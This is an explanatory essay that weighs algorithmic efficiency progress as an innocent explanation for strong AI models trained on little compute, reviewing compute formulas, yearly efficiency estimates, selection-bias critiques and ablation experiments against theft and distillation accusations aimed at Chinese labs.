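# Algorithmic efficiency gains as an innocent explanation for strong AI models trained on little compute

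## The theft argument and how efficiency is measured

To train a large language model, a developer adjusts billions of numbers (the model's parameters, or weights) until the model predicts text well. Training runs on specialised chips called GPUs, and developers measure the computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as one multiplication or addition. With a fixed method, more training computation gives a better model. Methods also improve, so a later developer can often match an earlier model with fewer operations. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, or software progress when they include better training data.

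The subject became political in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a Chinese company working under American limits on chip exports, released its R1 model. Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI, judged R1 roughly on par with OpenAI's o1 on benchmarks. The press reported a training cost of under $6 million, far less than American labs were spending. Some observers concluded that DeepSeek had hidden its real resources, and others that it had stolen from American labs. An innocent explanation is that DeepSeek had newer and better methods.

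### The argument in premises

Spelled out, the suspicion of theft goes like this:

1. The rival trained its model with an amount of computation C.
2. A model this good normally needs much more than C.
3. The rival's own methods cannot make up the difference.
4. So the rival took methods or weights from someone else.

The compute gap is the training compute observers would expect such a model to need, divided by the compute the developer reports. If observers expect 1e25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) and the developer reports 2e24, the gap is 5.

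Published efficiency gains and the rival's own can together close that gap. The word "normally" refers to an earlier model whose training compute people know, or think they know. If published methods have become 2.5 times as efficient since then, the 1e25 figure is out of date, and a competent lab with no secrets of its own would need only 4e24. The rival then has to find only another factor of 2 by itself, so it is much harder to argue that its own methods cannot make up the difference.

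None of this tests the claim that the rival used C. Someone who distrusts that number can conclude that the rival owns more chips than it admits. But if so, there is no gap for theft to explain. The charges of misreporting and theft are therefore competing explanations, although people have sometimes made both together.

### Who has argued this way

Howard Lutnick probably came closest to making the theft argument. At his Senate confirmation hearing for Commerce Secretary on 29 January 2025, he said that DeepSeek claimed to have made things "dirt cheap", asked how, and answered, "By leveraging what they've taken from us, stolen from us, or leveraged from us", according to Rev's transcript, *Howard Lutnick Confirmation Hearing*. When Senator John Curtis said he was sceptical that a Chinese model could be both cheaper and better than American ones, Lutnick replied that "it's easy to be cheaper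 if you steal it", according to a transcript from Curtis's office. Delaney (2025) quotes a blunter version from the same day: "They stole things. They broke in."

Lutnick's reasoning resembles the theft argument (too cheap, therefore stolen), but he started from a price and gave no figure for FLOP. Earlier in the hearing, he also said that DeepSeek had relied on Meta's open platform and on Nvidia chips, "which they bought tons of". Using a model that Meta gives away isn't breaking in, and tons of chips would make the compute gap smaller.

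Another prominent doubt that month was that DeepSeek had misstated what it used. Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which it couldn't talk about because of export controls. Elon Musk replied "Obviously" to a clip of the remarks, Fortune (2025) reported. Dylan Patel of the analysis firm SemiAnalysis gave the same number, according to Data Center Dynamics. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made a milder complaint, which Fortune (2025) reported in February. He called the cost claim "exaggerated and a little bit misleading" because DeepSeek seemed to have reported only its final training round. Neither the complaint about chips nor the one about cost was an accusation of stealing methods or weights.

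Epoch AI found the charge of underreporting implausible. It calculated that the published figures were, if anything, high for a model of that design and amount of training text. It said people doubted the figures because the model performed better than others trained with comparable resources, and it attributed that performance to algorithmic progress. The innocent explanation was therefore already being used in early 2025 to answer people who thought the reported computation was false.

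By 2026 the accusers had changed their argument. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic said the purpose was distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It denies that innovation alone explains the labs' fast progress, and says that this progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. That is close to claiming that a rival's own methods cannot make up for a compute gap. But Anthropic attributed the campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and similar traces, and the strength of this evidence does not depend on the size of the gap.

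The same goes for the accusation that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made in July 2026. He said the government had information that Moonshot used Anthropic's Fable model to help develop Kimi K3 (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). He also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with advanced Nvidia processors, which again would narrow any gap. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers criticized the lack of evidence and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. In September, Washington extended the charge to six Chinese labs, alleging millions of exchanges and requests, according to The New Indian Express' *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (2026).

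Distillation, legal or not, is different from copying weights. A lab that copies weights has a finished model, while a lab that distils has only another model's answers and still needs a network, a training method and chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations conflated the two when he said that China is "in effect, stealing the weights of our best AI models", a remark quoted in Mint's *American labs say China’s AI tigers are copycats*.

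80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* says that the US has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, but that Chinese models are only about six months behind. It asks how they can be this good, and answers that China could not keep up without American help. That is a fair question about two countries, but this 16-fold difference is not a compute gap in the sense used above. Many companies share each country's computing power, and they also use it to serve customers and run experiments. To find a compute gap, one would still need to know how much compute a particular model used and how much it should have needed.

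### Counting training compute

For a single model, the usual estimate takes one line:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the formula counts every token the model processes in training. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about 4 more. It computes one set of derivatives for the parameters and another to pass back to the previous layer, and each set requires about as much computation as the forward pass.

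The formula counts only active parameters because in a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token, so putting the larger number into the formula overstates its training compute eighteenfold. For example, a mixture-of-experts model with 40 billion active parameters and 8.3 trillion training tokens needs 6 × 40 billion × 8.3 trillion, or about 2e24 FLOP. A conventional model with 100 billion parameters, all of them active, and 16.7 trillion training tokens needs about 1e25 FLOP.

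The formula is a rule of thumb that omits the computation for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. That computation grows with the length of the text. The omission is usually harmless in the main training run, but it matters more in the reinforcement learning that turns a base model into a reasoning model, where the model writes long answers and learns from their scores. For R1, Epoch AI used 8 FLOP per active parameter per token instead of 6 for the first update after each batch of answers, because attention about doubled the compute needed to generate them.

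### The scaling curve and the compute-equivalent gain

If researchers train one design at several sizes and plot performance against training compute, with each step on the compute axis marking a tenfold increase, the points fall near a smooth line called the scaling curve. Performance is usually measured by loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. A common fit is L(C) = E + a·C^(−α), where E is the loss that no amount of compute removes, a sets the height of the curve above that floor, and α sets how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. An Epoch AI essay on software progress depicts a better method as moving the curve to the left, because the developer reaches the same performance with less compute.

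The size of that shift is the compute-equivalent gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) defines it as a function f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the performance of the old method with compute C. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) uses a simpler version, the compute of a baseline model divided by the compute of an equally good but more efficient one. This ratio is f at a single value of C.

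Using the earlier numbers, suppose an older recipe reaches some loss with 1e25 FLOP and a new recipe reaches the same loss with 2e24. Then f(1e25) = 1e25 / 2e24 = 5. The reported run fits the innocent explanation if and only if the new recipe really gives this fivefold gain and the lab could have arrived at it honestly.

Effective compute is the efficiency gain multiplied by the compute a developer actually used. The run of 2e24 FLOP has an effective compute of 5 × 2e24 = 1e25 FLOP, which is the amount the older recipe would have needed to do as well. The figure can be interpreted only if one knows which older recipe it refers to.

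Can the same lab spend 2e25 on the new recipe and claim an effective compute of 1e26? Only if the gain is still 5 at that size. Give the new recipe its own constants a′ and α′, keep the floor E the same for both, and set the two losses equal. The result is

f(C) = (a/a′)^(1/α′) · C^(1 − α/α′)

When α′ equals α the power of C vanishes, the curves run parallel on logarithmic axes, and the gain is a constant. When α′ is larger, the new curve is steeper and the gain grows with scale. Say α′ is 1.25 times α, and the gain is 5 where the old recipe uses 1e25. A new-recipe run of 2e23 FLOP then matches an old-recipe run of about 5.6e23, a gain of only 2.8, while a run of 2e25 matches about 1.8e26, a gain of 8.9. (These exponents are invented for illustration.)

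The effect appears in experiments. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM, and found a gain of 7.9 at one loss threshold and 29 at a lower, more demanding one. Steeper curves are one cause. Another is that developers learned to divide a compute budget better between a larger model and more training text. The old division wasted little compute in small runs but more and more in large ones. So a gain measured on small models may overstate or understate the gain for a frontier run.

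The choice of reference model can matter as much as the scale. Gundlach and colleagues show that progress across a series of models can look exponential against one baseline and be zero against another. Anyone who says that a model this good "normally" needs more than C should therefore name the older model they are comparing it with. They should also say how they measure performance, because experimenters mostly match models on loss, while public claims that a model is close to the frontier rest on benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune for benchmarks in ways that don't carry over to real use.

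The definition counts only the rival's own training run towards C. If a lab trains on answers from a stronger model, the compute that went into the stronger model isn't counted, and the run looks very efficient. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, using 3% of the teacher's training compute. (That isn't strictly a compute-equivalent gain, since 97% is not a match.) A large measured gain is thus compatible with the distillation that Anthropic alleges and can't by itself clear a lab.

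### FLOP, GPU-hours and dollars

Public debate about cheap models runs together three quantities: capability per FLOP, FLOP delivered per GPU-hour, and dollars per GPU-hour. The compute-equivalent gain measures improvement in capability per FLOP. The other two come in only when someone turns FLOP into money:

cost = training FLOP ÷ FLOP delivered per GPU-hour × dollars per GPU-hour

The cost of a training run can change even when the model and the compute used to train it stay the same. If the 2e24 FLOP run discussed earlier uses chips with a peak rate of 1e15 FLOP per second, it won't sustain that peak, because no training run does. Model FLOP utilization is the share of the peak that goes to useful model computation. At 30% utilization, each chip delivers about 1.1e18 FLOP an hour, so the run takes about 1.85 million GPU-hours and costs $3.7 million at $2 an hour. The cost falls to about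 $2.5 million if engineers raise utilization to 45%, and rises to $7.4 million if the rental price doubles instead.

A single design choice can improve one of these quantities and worsen another. Mixture-of-experts raises capability per FLOP but lowers utilization, because the chips lose time while tokens move between the GPUs that hold different experts. Epoch AI estimated DeepSeek-V3's utilization at only about 23% and said the real puzzle was why the run had been so expensive. Training with 8-bit numbers, by contrast, mainly lets each chip do more operations per hour, so it reduces GPU-hours and cost.

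Even careful writers sometimes switch units. Sanderson and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain in FLOP, but they get their estimate of 11 for DeepSeek-V3 over Meta's Llama 3.1-405B by dividing 30.84 million GPU-hours by 2.788 million. The two models were trained on different kinds of chip, which they list as a confounding factor. Dollars are a worse unit because the total depends on which costs are included. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* explains that DeepSeek multiplied its GPU-hours by a rental price and left out what it had paid for thousands of chips. That is a legitimate way to price one training run, but a poor way to estimate what a company would have to spend to match DeepSeek.

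The theft argument is about capability per FLOP. Anyone who starts from a price or a chip count, as Lutnick did with "dirt cheap", first has to convert it to FLOP using a rental rate, a chip type and a utilization figure. If a lab rents GPUs at half the hourly price, its bill halves but its compute gap stays the same.

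## What released models show about yearly efficiency gains

How much of a compute gap a rival can close honestly depends first on how fast published methods improve. The most direct test would be to train models with old and new recipes side by side at full size. Few researchers can afford that, so most estimates come from models that developers have already released. For each model, researchers need the training compute, some measure of capability and the release date. They state the improvement as a yearly factor, so 3x a year means that a developer can match last year's model with a third of the compute.

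Researchers estimate this factor from the data in two ways, which Epoch AI calls "fancy statistics" and "lines on a graph". In the first, they fit an equation linking compute, capability and date to all the models at once. In the second, they choose a capability level, find the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and draw a line through them.

### Fitting an equation to many models

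The best-known estimate is that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. It comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, who gathered over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. The measure of performance was loss on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, two collections of text that researchers have used for testing for many years. The authors started from a scaling law with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the amount of training text D:

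L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The second term is the error that comes from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too little text. To bring in the date, the authors replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow with the calendar year Y:

N_eff = N · exp(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

A billion parameters in 2020 are thus equivalent to more than a billion in the reference year Y₀, and the fit determines how many more. Since compute is about 6ND, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of N_eff and D_eff. In an invented example, if parameter efficiency doubles every 24 months and data efficiency every 12, effective compute doubles every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

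The researchers tried about 90 versions of the equation and kept one that best predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. It gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is 2.7x a year, which most people round to 3x, with an interval of about 1.8x to 5x. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still relies on this study for its figure of 2x to 6x a year. After an update to the data, Epoch AI now gives a much wider interval for the study's estimate, 1.5x to 64x.

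The study is now mostly of historical interest. Its data end in 2023, and it covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It also measures loss rather than benchmark results.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with the last problem by combining 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability number per model. The number works somewhat like a chess rating. Each benchmark gets a difficulty on the same scale, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The authors then related capability C to training compute F:

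C = k · log F + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with a given proportional increase in compute, and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

Estimating k requires models that share a recipe and differ only in compute, because improvements in methods would otherwise affect the slope. The authors had enough data for only three such families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. They used this value to calculate b for the other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. Since exp(0.297/0.168) is about 6, their main estimate is 6x a year.

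That number leans heavily on twelve Llama models, because k sits in the denominator of an exponent. Hold Δb at 0.3, and the k of the Llama 2 family (0.20) gives 4.5x a year, while the k of Llama 3.1 (0.12) gives 12x. The authors are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 slope but saw no strong reason to drop it. They also published several variants, and these are perhaps more informative than the headline, since nearly everything about the underlying data stays the same:

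| Calculation | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from three Llama families, trend among the most capable models | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Same k, trend among the most efficient models | 9x | 3x to 40x |
| k from four families, with distilled models included | 5x | 2x to 40x |
| k from all models, trend among the most capable | 2.7x | 1.1x to 6.5x |
| k from all models, trend among the most efficient | 3.5x | 2.6x to 4.8x |
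| Least squares on compute and date together | 20x | 7x to 40x |
| Lines through the cheapest models at each level | 10x | 2x to 400x |

The two lowest figures have a known bias. Newer models are both larger and better designed, so fitting one slope through all of them counts some of the gains from better methods as gains from compute. Least squares is meant to separate the two effects by including the date as a second variable, but they are hard to separate because compute and date rise together. This regression produced the highest rate of all the fitted equations.

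Epoch AI lists one more estimate of this kind, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), who got 3x a year with a 95% interval of 2x to 40x.

### Following the cheapest models

The line-drawing method requires no theory of how compute turns into capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues used it as a check. They took a narrow band of capability, found the first model in it, and kept each later model that reached the band with less compute than any earlier model. When at least three models qualified, the slope of the line through them gave a yearly efficiency factor. The last row of the table summarises ten such bands.

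*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses this as its main method. It covers models from 2023 to 2025, takes their compute from Epoch AI, and measures capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average over widely used benchmarks. Each level of the index gives its own slope. The median slope is 16x a year, and an average using Scher's subjective weights is about 60x. Overall, he expected 20x for the following year, lower than the title suggests, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

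As a sanity check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6e24 FLOP to train. About seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B did better with 7.8e23 FLOP, about one-eleventh as much. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, and it wrote about seven times as much text to complete the index. Generating that extra text takes compute every time someone uses the model, which offsets some of the saving in training. A method that counts only training compute misses this.

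A critic objected that Scher's result came mainly from two inefficient reference models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many observers believe Meta and xAI made up for weak methods with enormous amounts of compute. If so, the next model at the same level looks like a great advance even if its efficiency is only normal. The critic wanted separate rates for catching up with Llama or Grok and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

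Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57x to 44x, the median stayed at 16x, and the critic conceded that they had not driven the result. I don't think that disposes of the worry, though,

 because the slopes at individual levels still ran from about 2x to 30,000x a year. The largest comes from a level that Grok 3 reached first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about a week later, with far less compute by Epoch AI's estimate. Methods did not improve that much in a week. Two labs simply differed in efficiency, and the method recorded the difference as progress over time. Missing data make this worse. OpenAI's o1 may have reached the same level earlier and with less compute, but without a good compute estimate it couldn't enter the analysis, so Grok 3 became the reference.

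Scher and the critic disagreed less than it seemed. When asked how much less compute a developer would need after one year to match a DeepSeek model from September 2025, Scher forecast 20 times less and the critic about 13 times less, though the critic expected such benchmark figures to overstate the real gain. Sanderson and colleagues calculated an elevenfold gain for DeepSeek-V3, but they used Llama 3.1-405B as the baseline, so part of that gain may reflect Meta's inefficiency.

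The estimated pace of progress also depends on the performance level used for comparison. In image recognition, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that the choice of benchmark and threshold could change the estimate by about a factor of ten. If the target is easy, the new method seems to add little, because a slightly larger training run with the old method also reaches it. The old method might need an impractically large amount of compute to reach a hard target, so nearly all of the gain is attributed to the new method.

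OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3, which is five years older, but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI used the relation between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's models to convert this improvement into an efficiency gain of 2x to 5x a year.

### Prices as a cross-check

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of achieving a given benchmark score fell by 5x to 10x a year. Competition and cheaper chips also lower prices, so the authors restricted the data to open models and divided out the decline in hardware prices, which left a fall of about 3x a year.

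This matches the rate from 2024, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because prices reflect the cost of using a model, not of training it. By the 6ND formula, a developer who halves the parameters and doubles the training text uses the same training compute, but each answer costs about half as much. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, accepts the 3x but attributes most of it to the distillation of large models into small ones. It argues that the 3x, the eight-month halving and the 4x a year guessed by Anthropic's Dario Amodei describe three different things.

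### Why the estimates disagree

Epoch AI's best guess in 2026 was that algorithmic efficiency grows 10x a year across all stages of training combined, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. Epoch warned that its guess might change from day to day, and checked it against two released models. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so steady growth of 10x a year would make DeepSeek-V3's training recipe about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. That seems far more than the differences in their design could explain. Better data and efficiency gains that grow with scale may account for part of the discrepancy.

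More recent work hasn't settled the matter. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on government control of AI, quotes a range of 3x to 60x. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still found existing estimates an order of magnitude apart. In Tadepalli's model of whether AI research could speed itself up without more chips or people, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, more than all the other inputs combined.

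The most ordinary reason for the disagreement is a lack of data. Leading companies seldom publish their training compute, and benchmarks go out of use once models score close to the maximum, so few models have both a known compute figure and a score comparable across years. There is even less public data on post-training, the later stage that produces reasoning models.

Benchmark tuning can also make newer models look more efficient than they are. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks whose results AI companies publicise with benchmarks they ignore. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the publicised ones, but random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences of that size, so the test found no clear evidence of tuning. However, at the paper's average k, 0.12 units corresponds to a doubling of training compute, so an effect too small for this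 test to detect could still distort a comparison between two particular models.

Progress also differs between skills. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 model checkpoints from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores to expect from a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six tasks, limits fitted to earlier models still described later ones well, but in mathematics the limit kept rising. These results are hard to reconcile with a single rate of 10x a year for every skill, although ordinary developers may have moved towards a limit that the best ones had already reached.

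The equations also assume that a better method helps equally at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls this a misspecification because past progress has helped large training runs more than small ones.

### Whitfill's objection

The most damaging criticism concerns another assumption, that all labs are equally efficient at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that labs decide how much data and compute to use after they have seen how well their methods work. A lab whose methods are good enough to beat its competitors with a modest dataset has little reason to pay for a larger one. Models with small datasets then do surprisingly well, so the fitted effect of data is too weak and too much of the improvement is attributed to the passage of time. This makes the estimated yearly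 rate too high. If the labs with the largest datasets also have the best methods, the estimate is too low.

Whitfill had one piece of evidence about the size of the error. In the equation of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, the exponent β measures how quickly more text reduces the loss. β was about 0.37 in experiments that hold the method fixed, but about 0.04 in the fit to released models. The growth rate has β in its denominator, so a β that is nine times too small makes the growth rate nine times too large. Dividing the growth rate by nine turns 3x a year into the ninth root of 3, or about 1.13x a year.

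If efficiency gains were only 13% a year, the general trend could no longer support the innocent explanation. But Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass, and the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the scale of the models in their data. The note also simplifies the problem by considering only the data term. In its simulations, a true rate of 45% a year showed up as 16.5% when the correlation between data and quality was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5, though Whitfill warns against taking the sizes of these errors too seriously. Comparisons like the one between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b also make 13% look too low, although they include gains from better data and post-training. In Epoch AI's essay, a co-author of the 2024 study concedes that the objection may be devastating. It is a good reason to distrust the study's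 narrow interval, but it doesn't establish a rival rate.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) partly repairs the assumption. Its regression covers 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The regression gives each major developer its own level of efficiency, so one lab's permanent advantage over another is not counted as progress over time. Progress shared by all developers came to 7.5x between the first and last periods in the data. The midpoints of those periods are about 19 and a half months apart, so this is roughly 3.5x a year. Some of Whitfill's bias may remain, because a lab can still change the size of its next run after it finds a better method.

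The differences between models in the regression may matter more for the theft argument than its yearly rate. The most efficient developer used compute about 61 times as efficiently as the group of small developers. Among models from the same developer, after allowing for release date, the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as the 10th. If those differences follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about one model in eight is at least five times as efficient as its developer's average, so a fivefold gap is not very unusual. Some of the spread comes from measurement noise and models specialised for certain tasks, and Mertens and colleagues count teacher models among the possible sources of a developer's advantage. The results show that large differences are common, but not that every lab achieved them honestly.

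### Catch-up progress and progress at the frontier

Scher distinguishes two meanings of algorithmic progress. Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the gain in the best models' capability that comes from better methods. Catch-up progress is easier to observe because the earlier and later models both exist. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating how well an old training recipe would have done with an amount of compute that nobody tried it with.

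Catch-up can be faster because a follower knows the target is reachable, may be able to read how others reached it, and can train on text written by existing models. In data from Mertens and colleagues, the least compute used to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers and about 8,000-fold when small developers were included. But at the frontier, the compute of the best model grew nearly 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, and scale accounted for 80 to 90% of performance.

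The catch-up rate is the right one for judging a follower's compute gap, because the follower is matching a model that already exists. But most of the evidence on catch-up comes from capability levels well below the frontier, which many models have had time to reach. In Scher's data, the highest levels had only one or two models on the trend line. Applying a rate of 16x or 60x to a follower only a few months behind the world's best model therefore means extrapolating from lower capability levels.

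Catch-up rates can also include gains from distillation. If a lab is accused of copying weights, it is fair to count whatever it could have gained by training on outputs it was allowed to use. But when the accusation is unauthorised distillation, treating distillation gains as innocent assumes the accusation is false. Ho, Denain and colleagues leave models known to be distilled out of their main estimate, and including them changed it only from 6x to 5x. That is mildly reassuring, but labs often don't disclose distillation, so the main estimate may include some distilled models too.

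### From a yearly rate to an expected gain

To apply a yearly rate to a particular model, one needs the number of months between the release of the reference model and the release of the follower's model:

gain = rate^(months/12)

| Yearly rate | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.7x | 3x | 5.2x |
| 6x | 2.4x | 6x | 14.7x |
| 10x | 3.2x | 10x | 31.6x |

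The trend alone would close the fivefold gap in the earlier example in about 18 months at 3x a year, 11 months at 6x and just over 8 months at 10x. At Whitfill's 1.13x, it would take 13 years. With Epoch AI's interval of 2x to 50x a year, the expected gain is 1.4x to 7x after six months and 2.8x to about 350x after 18 months, so the trend can't rule out much over the longer period.

Over short periods, differences between labs matter more than the trend. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Even at 10x a year, one month of progress gives only a 1.2x gain, so nearly all of the fivefold difference must have some other source. Ho, Denain and colleagues note that a careless analyst could annualise the difference to 5^12, or about 240 million times a year. Similarly, the trend gives a follower six months behind its reference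 model a factor of only about 2 or 3. Whether the follower could have found the rest of the savings by itself depends on how much compute its particular methods save.

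## What controlled experiments show about individual improvements

An ablation can show how much compute a single change saves. The experimenter takes a working training recipe, removes or swaps one component, trains the model again, and compares how much compute the two versions need to reach the same loss. Comparing released models can't show this because they differ in many ways at once.

Suppose the full recipe reaches the target loss after 1e15 FLOP, and the same recipe with one older component needs 1.4e15 FLOP. The newer component has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.4. The target must be a loss that the weaker version can reach. The experimenter also has to retune the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, for each version, because a rate that suits one may work poorly for the other.

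Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They tried several learning rates for each variant and set the target at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant reached. They have revised their paper since its first release, and many published comments still quote the old numbers. The figures here come from the current version unless stated otherwise.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
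|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer instead of after it | 1.87x |
| AdamW optimizer instead of stochastic gradient descent | 1.67x |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17x |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | 1.09x |
| Choice among three learning-rate schedules | under 1.05x |

Normalization keeps the numbers passing through the network in a steady range, and RMSNorm does this more simply than LayerNorm. The optimizer is the rule for adjusting the parameters. Position encoding gives the model the order of the tokens, and the activation function is a nonlinear step inside each layer. The standard choices for these components in modern models each save less than half the compute.

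Each number is also a rough estimate. For rotary encoding, earlier work cited by Gundlach and colleagues found gains of 10 to 30%, while Sanderson and colleagues estimated 70%. The benefit probably depends on text length, and the 1.44x comes from training on passages of only 128 tokens.

### Combining the gains

Two changes that separately save factors of 2 and 3 may save less than a factor of 6 together. Gundlach and colleagues tested how gains combine by reverting four components of a modern model at once, which gave them something close to the Transformer of 2017. The modern version was 1.33 times as efficient, while multiplying the separate gains predicted 3.55 times. When they went back further, to the older LSTM design, the measured gain was 7.9x and the product of the separate gains was 21.7x.

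They explain the shortfall by comparing a training recipe to a car. A Model T engine may run worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T, because the parts around it don't fit it. That test would overstate how much better the modern engine is. Similarly, an ablation puts an old component into a recipe that developers tuned around its replacement, so the measured loss of efficiency includes the mismatch. Reverting everything together removes the mismatch, because the old parts fit each other.

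The size of the shortfall depends on the method. The 1.33x comes from curves fitted to models of several sizes. Individual training runs gave 2.7x, which isn't very far below the predicted 3.55x. For the LSTM comparison, however, switching from fitted curves to individual runs lowered the gain from 7.9x to 5.9x.

Sanderson and colleagues found hardly any shortfall in their experiments. They trained small GPT-2-style models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, adding components to a plain baseline. One component was FlashAttention, which speeds up attention by moving less data inside the chip.

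| Added to the baseline | Gain, 50M model | Gain, 110M model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| FlashAttention | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| All three, predicted by multiplying | 3.65x | 1.92x |
| All three, measured | 3.48x | 1.80x |

The direction of the experiment may explain the difference. Taking a part out of a finished recipe causes a mismatch that adding one to a plain recipe doesn't. These three changes also do quite separate jobs. Either way, someone who multiplies published gains together to explain a strong model trained on little compute should treat the product as an upper bound, and the true total could be much lower.

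FlashAttention also shows that FLOP savings may be a poor guide to time savings. It barely changed the number of operations, but shortened training from 106 to 83 minutes on the smaller model and from 484 to 320 minutes on the larger one.

### Gains that grow with compute

The trend study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implies that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Most of the individual improvements are small, and at the scale of the ablations, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of less than 100x, even after adding estimates from the literature for data, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts.

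To find the rest, they trained a modern Transformer, the reverted Transformer and an LSTM at many sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory, whereas a Transformer uses attention to look back at earlier tokens directly. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design, subtracted 1.9 from every loss, which they treated as the part that no amount of compute removes, and fitted a scaling curve to the best results.

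The exponent α, which sets how quickly loss falls with compute, was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. By the formula for two curves with different slopes, the Transformer's gain grows as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, so each tenfold increase in C nearly doubles the gain. The gain was 7.9x at a loss 3.4 above the floor (the ablations' target of 5.3 minus the floor of 1.9) and 29x at 2.5 above it. It was about 77x when extrapolated to the compute developers used in 2017, the year the Transformer appeared.

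The reverted Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one. On those figures, ten times more compute raises the gain from the later refinements by only about 10%. Replacing the AdamW optimizer with stochastic gradient descent also barely changed the slope. The step from the LSTM to the Transformer changed the curve's slope, while later refinements shifted the curve a little to the left.

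Sanderson and colleagues had earlier proposed this distinction between compute-dependent and compute-independent improvements. They tested two compute-dependent ones, sparse attention (each token attends to only some of the earlier tokens) and multi-query attention (parallel attention units share their stored keys and values). Both hurt the 50-million-parameter model, with gains of 0.52x and 0.67x, where 1x means no change. In the larger model, the gains were close to 1x, at 0.96x and 0.93x.

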